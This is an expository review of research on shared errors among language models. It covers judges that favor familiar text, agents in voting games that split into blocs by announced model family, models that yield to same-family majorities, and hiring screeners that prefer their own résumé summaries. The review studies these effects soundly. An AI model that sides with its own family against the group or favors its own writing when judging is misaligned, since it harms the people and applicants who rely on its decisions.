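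Studies from 2026 confirm that current models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Every model also failed on the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when Chen asked them without answer options, so the options don't fully explain the shared failures.

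Shared errors also appear in more specialized work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

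These studies show that the overlap is large, but not that it is still growing. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense traps. The five most similar pairs came from the weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. These results don't establish that overlap is shrinking, because the study measured shared failures as a fraction of all questions that either model failed, without adjusting for accuracy. Weak models would look more alike on this measure even if their mistakes were unrelated. Two unrelated models that each fail 60% of questions would overlap by 43%, and two that each fail 10% would overlap by 5%.

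### Choosing a judge from another company

A common way to avoid favoritism is to use a judge from another company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether this prevents shared mistakes. They used 15 open models from five families and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. For the family comparison, they used a simple classifier to get each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text.

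Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, 4% of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but both error rates fell to 15%, the figure would be 6.8%. In this example, improving accuracy helps more than switching to a model from another family.

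The models in this study assessed fixed claims rather than each other's writing, so the study doesn't measure favoritism directly. But if a judge accepts wrong answers because it would have given the same ones, a small drop in shared errors should reduce that favoritism only slightly.

Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models from two vendors. The two kinds of judge tended to err on the same items, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model. The researchers couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, unstated conventions in the grading or disagreement among the human raters.

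Using a judge from another company keeps a model from scoring its own text and may reduce family preference. The judge can still favor models that share its mistakes, and adding more judges helps less if they share those mistakes too. An answer key is the most direct remedy. If a full key would cost too much, an evaluator can check a sample of answers by hand and measure how much each judge inflates each model's score, as Kim and colleagues recommend. Neither approach works for open-ended requests with no correct answer, and CAPA doesn't cover those either.

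## Agents told which family their partners belong to

Most judges in the earlier experiments were not told who had written the text they judged. Agents that work together often know which model each one runs on, because a system prompt, an agent's name or a message header can reveal it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information changes how well a group cooperates.

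### Two games with no reward for siding with relatives

The agents ran on fairly small open models from five families: Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3, Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7. Groups of nine agents used three families, groups of 12 used four and groups of 25 used all five. In half the experiments every family had the same number of agents, and in the other half one family had more than the rest.

In each round, every agent votes and sends a short message, along with its vote, to two other agents of its choice. It sees only the messages that others send to it. There were two games:

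- Leader Election: the agents vote for a leader. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
- Exclusion: the agents vote to remove one of their number, which takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 for groups of 25.

The whole group succeeds or fails together. No agent earns anything by backing a relative, and the instructions don't mention factions. The researchers varied only what the agents knew about one another:

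- No labels: agents have only numbers.
- True labels: the prompt tells an agent that it is, say, a Qwen agent, and lists the family of every other agent.
- Shuffled labels: every agent gets the name of a family that isn't its own, and the others see the same false name.
- Colors: words such as "teal" and "coral" replace the family names. In some games the colors match the real families, and in others they cut across them.

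To measure clustering, the researchers recorded who agreed with whom. If agent 1 writes to agent 2 in four rounds, and in three of them agent 2 then casts the vote that agent 1 announced, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a weight of 0.75. The researchers divided the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. This ratio is 1 if the label makes no difference.

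A standard algorithm also sorted the agents into communities by how many times each pair agreed. A second score measures how well these communities match the labels. It is about 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. Del Giudice and colleagues counted an experiment as showing a split only if both scores were clearly above chance across its 50 runs.

Pairs that never exchange a message count as zero in the ratio. An agent that writes only to others with its own label therefore raises the ratio, even if agents with other labels would have agreed with it just as often. The measures reflect both whom agents talk to and whom they agree with.

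### Groups split along the announced label

Groups split in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels and in none of the 12 without labels. The table gives the range of community scores.

| Condition | Leader Election | Exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels, compared with real families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels, compared with announced families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
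| Shuffled labels, compared with real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The last two rows describe the same games, in which the communities matched the false names much more closely than the real families. The real families passed the test in only two experiments, both with nine agents divided 4/3/2. With that split, if every agent gets a false name, all the members of one real family must get the same one.

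In one game, the prompt told a Qwen model that it was a GPT model. The model switched its vote to a candidate labeled GPT and wrote to an ally, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." The models were unlikely to notice such errors. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly only 35% of the time without a label, and they repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one.

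The groups also split when agents were labeled with colors instead of family names. In Exclusion, the community score reached 0.95, higher than any score with family names. Since a color has no reputation, the agents can't have been reacting only to what they had learned about Qwen or GPT.

Whether models are actually related may still matter a little. In all six Leader Election comparisons, false family names produced looser communities than true ones. Related models probably make similar choices, which would help hold their communities together.

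These games probably exaggerate how much a label affects agents' choices. At the start of Leader Election, only a number and a label distinguish the candidates, so the label is an obvious basis for choosing. Agents are also told that the leader will speak to humans for the group, which gives them a reason to care who wins. To test whether the split would persist when agents had something else to base their choice on, the researchers had groups answer 198 graduate-level science questions by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. With true labels, the community scores were between 0.28 and 0.40, so the split persisted.

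### What the split cost

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | With true labels | With shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 72% |
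| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 62% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that, across the two games, true labels lowered success from 96% to 81% and increased rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%. The success figures match the average of the first five rows, which leaves out the 25-agent Exclusion game that groups nearly always lost anyway. More than 40% of the fall comes from the 12-agent Exclusion game alone. With shuffled labels, the same five rows average 86%.

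Blocs make it harder to elect a leader. A group of nine needs seven votes, so if it divides into three blocs of three, even two blocs voting together fall one vote short.

On the science questions, labels could also lead a group to the wrong answer. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable." A round later, after two Qwen agents sent it the wrong answer, it adopted that answer. The group eventually elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

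### Labels and familiar text are separate influences

This favoritism is different from a judge's unprompted preference for familiar text. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the other agents' messages. Messages from real relatives were slightly more predictable in every condition, including the games without labels, where no clusters formed, so familiarity alone wasn't enough to divide a group. But agents did assign higher probability to the votes of others with the same announced label, whether or not the label was true. Familiar style also had less opportunity to influence the agents than it would in a judging experiment, because they exchanged short messages and weren't rating the writing.

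*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) shows that the two influences differ in current frontier judges. Three judges scored 90 texts written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Popov changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". The first column of numbers shows how much higher a judge scored its own family's texts under a neutral filename than the other pairings of judge and writer would predict. The second shows how much higher those texts scored when the filename named the judge's own family instead of a rival. Both columns are in points on a ten-point scale.

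| Judge | Effect of its own family's text | Effect of its own family's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The text affected scores more than the label did for all three judges, and it lowered the scores of Claude's own family. On four documents that Popov had written without AI, labels naming the judge's own family changed the average score by no more than 0.1 points in either direction. But the effect on some individual documents was large. When the filename named Claude instead of a rival, Claude scored the same text between 0.56 points lower and 0.75 points higher, depending on the document.

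Stating authorship more plainly has a more consistent effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and leniency and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

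The wording may explain why these labels had a larger effect than Popov's filenames. A judge that reads "your own" doesn't have to infer how the work relates to it, as it does with a filename. Del Giudice's prompts made the connection similarly clear by giving an agent a label and showing the same label on others.

A brand name's reputation can also affect scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised scores from all the judges tested and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. When a test uses real brand names, a judge that favors its own label may therefore be responding to the brand's general reputation rather than to the label being its own.

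### Yielding to a same-family majority

An agent can also favor its family by giving up a correct answer when other models in the family disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, all older than those in the cooperation games. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it was asked again in a new conversation, where seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. The participants gave only a letter, so familiar prose could not influence the model.

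Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they did so when labels identified the majority as members of the model's own group or of another group.

| Kind of group | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Meaningless color | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

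Ten of the 12 models yielded more often to a majority from their own family than to an unlabeled one, but the average rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). This is due to one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which yielded 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. Excluding that model, the average rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.0017). Excluding a model after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion, but the count of ten out of 12 includes every model. If each model were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the models come from only three families.

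The rise is probably real, but it isn't specific to model families, since a meaningless color produced a rise of the same size. The models' trust fell more for partners from the other family than it rose for partners from their own. The other family was always GPT, so GPT's reputation could explain some of the drop to 6.9%, although the drop was even larger for colors.

The models did worse when a participant from another family gave the correct answer. When six participants from the model's own family gave the wrong answer and one GPT participant gave the right one, the models chose the wrong answer 21.6% of the time. In a team that mixes vendors, the agent that spots a mistake may well come from a different family than the others.

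Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. The rates for family labels fell to 8.1% and 4.7%, neither clearly different from the new unlabeled rate of 6.7%. But reasoning doesn't always prevent such effects. It can lead a model back to the right answer to an exam question, but Del Giudice's agents were electing a leader, which has no right answer, and they often reasoned for thousands of characters and still split.

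### Copying what the group does

A label may matter mostly because agents use it to decide whose behavior to copy. Yujiao Chen tested this explanation in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen put eight agents, all running on the same model, into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

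The label alone had a large effect only when agents couldn't keep any points for themselves. In that case, on the 12 OpenAI models with a sizable label effect, the label led an agent to give its own group's member about 6 more points than the other candidate. When agents could keep points, the effect shrank to about 2 points. What they had seen in earlier rounds then mattered more, adding between about 3.5 and 8 points of favoritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

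Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. For each history, the table shows how many more points agents gave to a member of their own group than to a member of the other group.

| Model | Each group had favored itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's own group had favored the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
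| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Favoritism nearly vanished when past treatment had been even, and it reversed in all 18 models when the agent's own group had favored outsiders. A fixed attachment to one's own group can't explain the reversal. The candidates' individual records also mattered. When the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

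This is good evidence that agents copy the behavior they see, but the groups were arbitrary, so the experiment doesn't test family labels directly. The size of the effect also depends on how the prompt is phrased. A plain-prose version eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

Copying could explain how a split grows in Del Giudice's games: once a few agents campaign for their own label, others see them and follow. It doesn't explain how the split starts. In the first round of one Exclusion game, before any messages had arrived, an agent labeled Nemotron was planning to coordinate with "other Nemotron agents". Siding with a label doesn't lower an agent's own score in these games, so the games resemble the version of Chen's task in which a label alone had the most influence.

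Some newer models may not start a split between families. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no effect from the family labels even when favoritism carried no penalty, and in live games Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But the scripted histories show that Astra and Sonnet would join in if others showed favoritism first. A mixed team could therefore split even if only some of its models are inclined to favor their own family.

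### Whether this is family loyalty

When the labels are true, agents back others from their own family, give the family as a reason, and do so at the group's expense. "Family loyalty" is a fair description of this behavior but a misleading explanation, because when someone changed the labels, the agents mostly followed the labels instead of staying with their real family. In another of Chen's tests, agents that had moved to a new group divided points between a stranger from the old group and a stranger from the new one. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, they favored the stranger from the new group.

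An agent may also have a strategic reason to side with a similar one. If two agents reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which makes cooperation safer when either could gain by betraying the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling agents how similar their partners are can make them cooperate more, though models differ greatly in how they respond. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves could raise or lower their contributions to a common pool, whereas loyalty should have raised them.

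If the label causes the split, the obvious remedy is to hide it. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend keeping model names in the software that manages the agents and out of the agents' prompts. That worked in their games, but it may not hide the family from every model. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) found that removing names from political analyses does not fully conceal which family wrote them, because the style still gives clues. Hiding the names also doesn't address a judge's preference for familiar text.

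## Employers screening applicants with the same model

Labels can make agents act as a group, but models can also act alike without any information about one another. When several employers screen applicants with the same model, their overlapping decisions can hurt both applicants and employers.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value, which is the same for both firms but hidden from them. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

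In an example we constructed, one of three applicants is good, and a firm gains 1 by hiring that person and nothing by hiring anyone else. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first with probability 0.8, and a human evaluator does so with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each ranks the good applicant last.

- Both firms use the algorithm: whoever goes first hires the good applicant with probability 0.8. If the algorithm is wrong, the second firm makes the same mistake. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each expects 0.40.
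- Both use human evaluators: the first firm succeeds with probability 0.6. If it fails, the second has its own chance of 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.84, or 0.42 each.
- One uses each: the firm with the algorithm expects ½ × (0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.56, and the firm with the human expects ½ × (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36.

| A firm's own choice | Payoff if its rival uses the algorithm | Payoff if its rival uses a human |
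| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Human | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the good applicant 80% of the time, compared with 84% if neither had adopted it. This happens even without an outside shock, such as a recession that makes the algorithm's training data obsolete. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow every driver.

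The loss occurs only within a certain range of accuracy and disappears when the algorithm is much better than people. With these human evaluators, both firms adopt the algorithm once its accuracy passes 75%, but they are better off sharing it only once it passes 84%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some harmful level of accuracy exists however good the human evaluators are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on a shared one. Second, that firm must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often fails to hire the best applicant.

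Some standard models of ranking error meet both conditions, but the Plackett–Luce model doesn't. It fills each place in the ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining applicants. The next name on a shared list is therefore as good, on average, as the first available name on a fresh one, so sharing a list does no harm.

The losses in the paper's numerical examples are small. In one, with two firms and three applicants, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put an upper limit on the loss (this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original model). The best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as an equilibrium, where no firm gains by switching on its own. This holds for any number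 of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings.

The proof concerns the people whom the firms would hire in the best arrangement. If earlier firms at the equilibrium have already hired at least half of those people's total value, the equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available when the firms that would have hired them come to choose. Each firm could expect to do at least that well by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best possible value.

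In our illustration, firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a human. The good applicant is then hired 92% of the time, which is 1.15 times the 80% at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example. It requires that, for any two places in the ranking, evaluators be at least as likely to put the applicants in those places in the right order as in the wrong one, and our evaluators never rank the good applicant second. The theorem also assumes that no hire has negative value. Without that assumption, Kleinberg and Raghavan could construct cases in which sharing turns a gain into a loss. Even where the theorem's limit applies, it allows a loss of half the possible value, so it is only mildly reassuring.

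### Measuring repeated rejection

For applicants, the main worry is outcome homogenization, in which every employer rejects the same people. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure it:

homogenization = share of people whom every firm rejects / product of the firms' rejection rates

Multiplying the firms' rejection rates gives the share of applicants whom every firm would reject if the decisions were independent. If three firms each reject 20% of applicants, that share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. The score is the actual share rejected by every firm divided by this expected share. If 6% of applicants are actually rejected by all three, the score is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5. A score of 1 means the firms' decisions overlap no more than independent ones would.

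The highest possible score depends on how selective the firms are. If these three always made the same decision, they would all reject the same 20% of applicants, for a score of 25. Three such firms that rejected half of their applicants would score only 4. Scores from different job markets are therefore hard to compare.

A score above 1 also doesn't prove that the firms share anything, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose each firm rejects 5% of strong applicants and 35% of weak ones, and the pool is half of each. Each firm still rejects 20% overall. Even if the three firms judge every applicant independently, about 2.2% of the pool will get three rejections, which is a score of 2.7. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this point about the whole field. It found that signs of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's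 choices, including how much agreement to expect without monoculture.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict several things from loan and census records, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people, and others from separate samples of the same population. Models that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often than models that didn't, but average accuracy was almost identical, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. Checking group averages could have missed it too, because the census results showed little homogenization of racial groups.

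In one experiment, models predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on CLIP, a network that links images and text, as a shared foundation model (the researchers' term for a base model that developers adapt to many tasks). These models failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

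Models built on CLIP showed more homogenization when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole network. A test with the language model RoBERTa gave the same result, but it could compare only groups, not individuals. These were small models predicting different things, so the results are only a loose guide to what happens when employers give one large model the same task. An employer who only writes a prompt leaves the network unchanged, which is closer to the method that produced more homogenization.

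Models trained on the same data don't always fail the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether several accurate models trained on one dataset could make different mistakes. If a person's bad result comes from chance events during training, retraining can help. For one class of training methods, the risk that every model fails such a person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

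Retraining can't make up for missing data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual background, and the models learn from a random sample of 100 people. The sample has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, in which case every model may reject such applicants. With 500 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated rejection in real hiring, using 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees in the role from random people in its database, then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend.

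The pymetrics screening models had a lot in common with one another, though they weren't language models. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed share of people rejected from every position was above it for every number of applications.

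Some of this was automatic, because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. But very few people applied to two companies that used the same model, so most of the excess probably came from different models giving similar weight to the same game results.

The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who never got a callback was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralized screening. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so the companies had few real differences in quality to agree on. Real pymetrics applicants did differ in quality, but the data include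 no independent measure of it, so we can't tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

The team also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so the shared vendor didn't shut anyone in the sample out of every job. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, but only for jobs that overlapped with their real choices. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

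### Résumés written by the screening model

Language models add another problem, because applicants can write with the same model that screens them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without seeing anything else.

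After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, the five larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. Smaller models had weaker preferences, with gaps of 28 points for Mistral 7B, 11.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and none for Llama 3.2 1B.

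Statistics about wording can't fully measure a summary's quality, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the pairs. The three models they checked usually chose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better. Most models also preferred their own version, though usually less strongly, when they had only polished the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one.

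The preference was much less consistent when a model compared its own summary with another model's. The table shows each judge's preference for its own summaries before any adjustment for quality. A negative number means the judge preferred the other model's summaries.

| Judge | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama 3.3 70B | Against DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | – | 45% | −39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | – | −6.7% |
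| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 69% | – |

These numbers look different when the judges are compared with one another, as in the four-family panel. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's by 39%, so DeepSeek's choice may have been right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each rated their own summaries much higher relative to Llama's than Llama did. That gap could reflect self-preference, but Llama may also have been poor at telling the summaries apart.

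After adjusting for wording, DeepSeek still had a preference of 12% to 15.5% for its own summaries, while Llama had little preference and GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's. When the researchers used human ratings to measure quality instead, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries. The models' very large preference for their own summaries over human ones therefore looks mostly like a general preference for AI writing, plus some self-preference.

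To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated screening in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the screening model, and the screener picked four of the ten. An unbiased screener would have picked two of each kind on average. The paper reports that candidates using the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

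If 60% is a ratio, the screener filled about 2.5 of the four places with its own summaries. But the paper uses the same wording elsewhere for differences in percentage points, which would mean 3.5 places. The bias is substantial either way. However, the simulation didn't include candidates who wrote with a different model. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so applicants who use DeepSeek might do just as well with a GPT-4o screener.

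Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced the preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Using a majority vote of the screener and the two smallest Llama models reduced GPT-4o's preference more, to 30%. However, the two small models can outvote the large one, and they may show little preference because they are bad at evaluating résumés. An employer would need to check whether the vote still picks good candidates.

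### The same advantage at every employer

If one employer's screener favors AI-written résumés, someone who writes without AI can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the other employers use the same screener. Suppose five employers each shortlist 40% of their applicants, and half of all applicants write with the model that the screener runs on. The screener shortlists 49% of the people who use that model and 31% of those who don't, a ratio of about 1.6. The table shows our own calculation of how many applicants all five employers would reject.

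| How the five employers decide | Applicants writing without AI | Applicants using the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, with no bias | 8% | 8% |
| With the same bias, but otherwise independently | 16% | 3% |
| By repeating one screener's decision | 69% | 51% |

In the second row, a shared bias alone doubles the risk for people who write without AI. In the third row, applicants also lose the benefit of a second opinion, so even those who use the right model have about an even chance of being rejected by every employer.

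If employers switched to different screening models, that would only partly solve the problem. If each model favored only its own writing, an applicant's choice of writing tool would help at only some employers. But if most models prefer AI writing in general, people who write without AI will be at a disadvantage almost everywhere. Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, so their assessments won't be fully independent.

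Human managers may object to AI-written applications. The blogger elmerdata (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, cites a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools. In it, 49% called heavily AI-generated applications a red flag. A résumé that does well with the screening model could therefore do badly with the manager who reads it next.

Real employers probably fall between the second and third rows of the table. They write their own prompts and have different jobs to fill, so even a shared model won't always give them the same answer. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's answers. This is good evidence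 against the most extreme version of the worry, but it doesn't rule out a common bias like the one in the second row.

How much this matters also depends on how many employers use the same model, and public figures on that are poor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite a report that, as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue. In 2021, HireVue said its customers included over 30% of the Fortune 100. These figures are for customers of one vendor, which can supply different models to different customers. At pymetrics, only 142 pairs of employers shared a model, about 1% of all possible pairs.

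The Resume Genius survey from June 2026 is more recent, but it measures adoption instead of concentration. It found that 58% of hiring managers used AI to screen applicants, up from 35% a year earlier. Neither kind of figure shows how many screening tools run on the same base model or on models derived from it. Even a complete list of vendors wouldn't show this, because a vendor could build its product on another company's model.

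### Whether a shared screener leaves more people without jobs

The table of rejections may overstate the harm of sharing a model because it holds each employer's shortlist fixed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top applicant, who then leaves the pool, so the second firm hires the runner-up, even though the first firm rejected that person.

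This is a strong reply to the claim that a shared screener would raise unemployment, but it assumes that employers keep going down the list until they fill every job. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that employers might instead pursue the same few candidates and fail to hire anyone.

Firms that screen applicants in the same way can end up hiring fewer good workers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all applicants are highly productive and two firms together have enough jobs for half of the applicants. Each firm can score applicants from their CVs or from their letters, which are equally informative but contain unrelated errors. If both firms use CVs, 69% of the people they hire are highly productive. If one uses CVs and the other uses letters, the figure rises to 73%, because a good applicant whom one firm misjudges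 gets another chance with the other.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) proves that the advantage of firms judging applicants independently grows with the number of firms. With independent judgments, an applicant needs to impress only one firm, so competition for places raises every firm's standard. A weak applicant may get a lucky score, but a strong one is more likely to meet the higher standard. If extreme errors are rare enough and there are enough firms, they collectively hire almost only the best applicants.

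That can take many firms. Extending the CV-and-letter example to ten independent firms with the same total number of jobs raises the share of highly productive hires to 81%, and extending it to a hundred firms raises the share to 88%.

Applicants can benefit when employers screen with the same model. If firms share a score, anyone who meets one firm's standard meets them all and can choose their favorite. If firms score independently, applicants more often have to take a job they like less. Independent scoring also gives a bigger advantage to people who can send many applications. A shared model may therefore raise a strong applicant's chance of getting their favorite job while lowering their chance of getting any job.

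In Peng and Garg's model, a shared screener doesn't necessarily shut out more people, but more of those it shuts out would have been hired if firms could see every applicant's true value. The model doesn't cover bias against a particular group, such as people who write without AI.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent judgments can be more accurate, but argue that a shared algorithm could combine them. The CV-and-letter example supports this. If both firms used a single score that averaged the two sources, we calculate that 76% of their hires would be highly productive, compared with 73% from separate judgments. But the shared algorithm has to include the information that the separate judgments would have used. Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure that combining many firms' algorithms is practical, and a single language model that every employer rents isn't such a combination.

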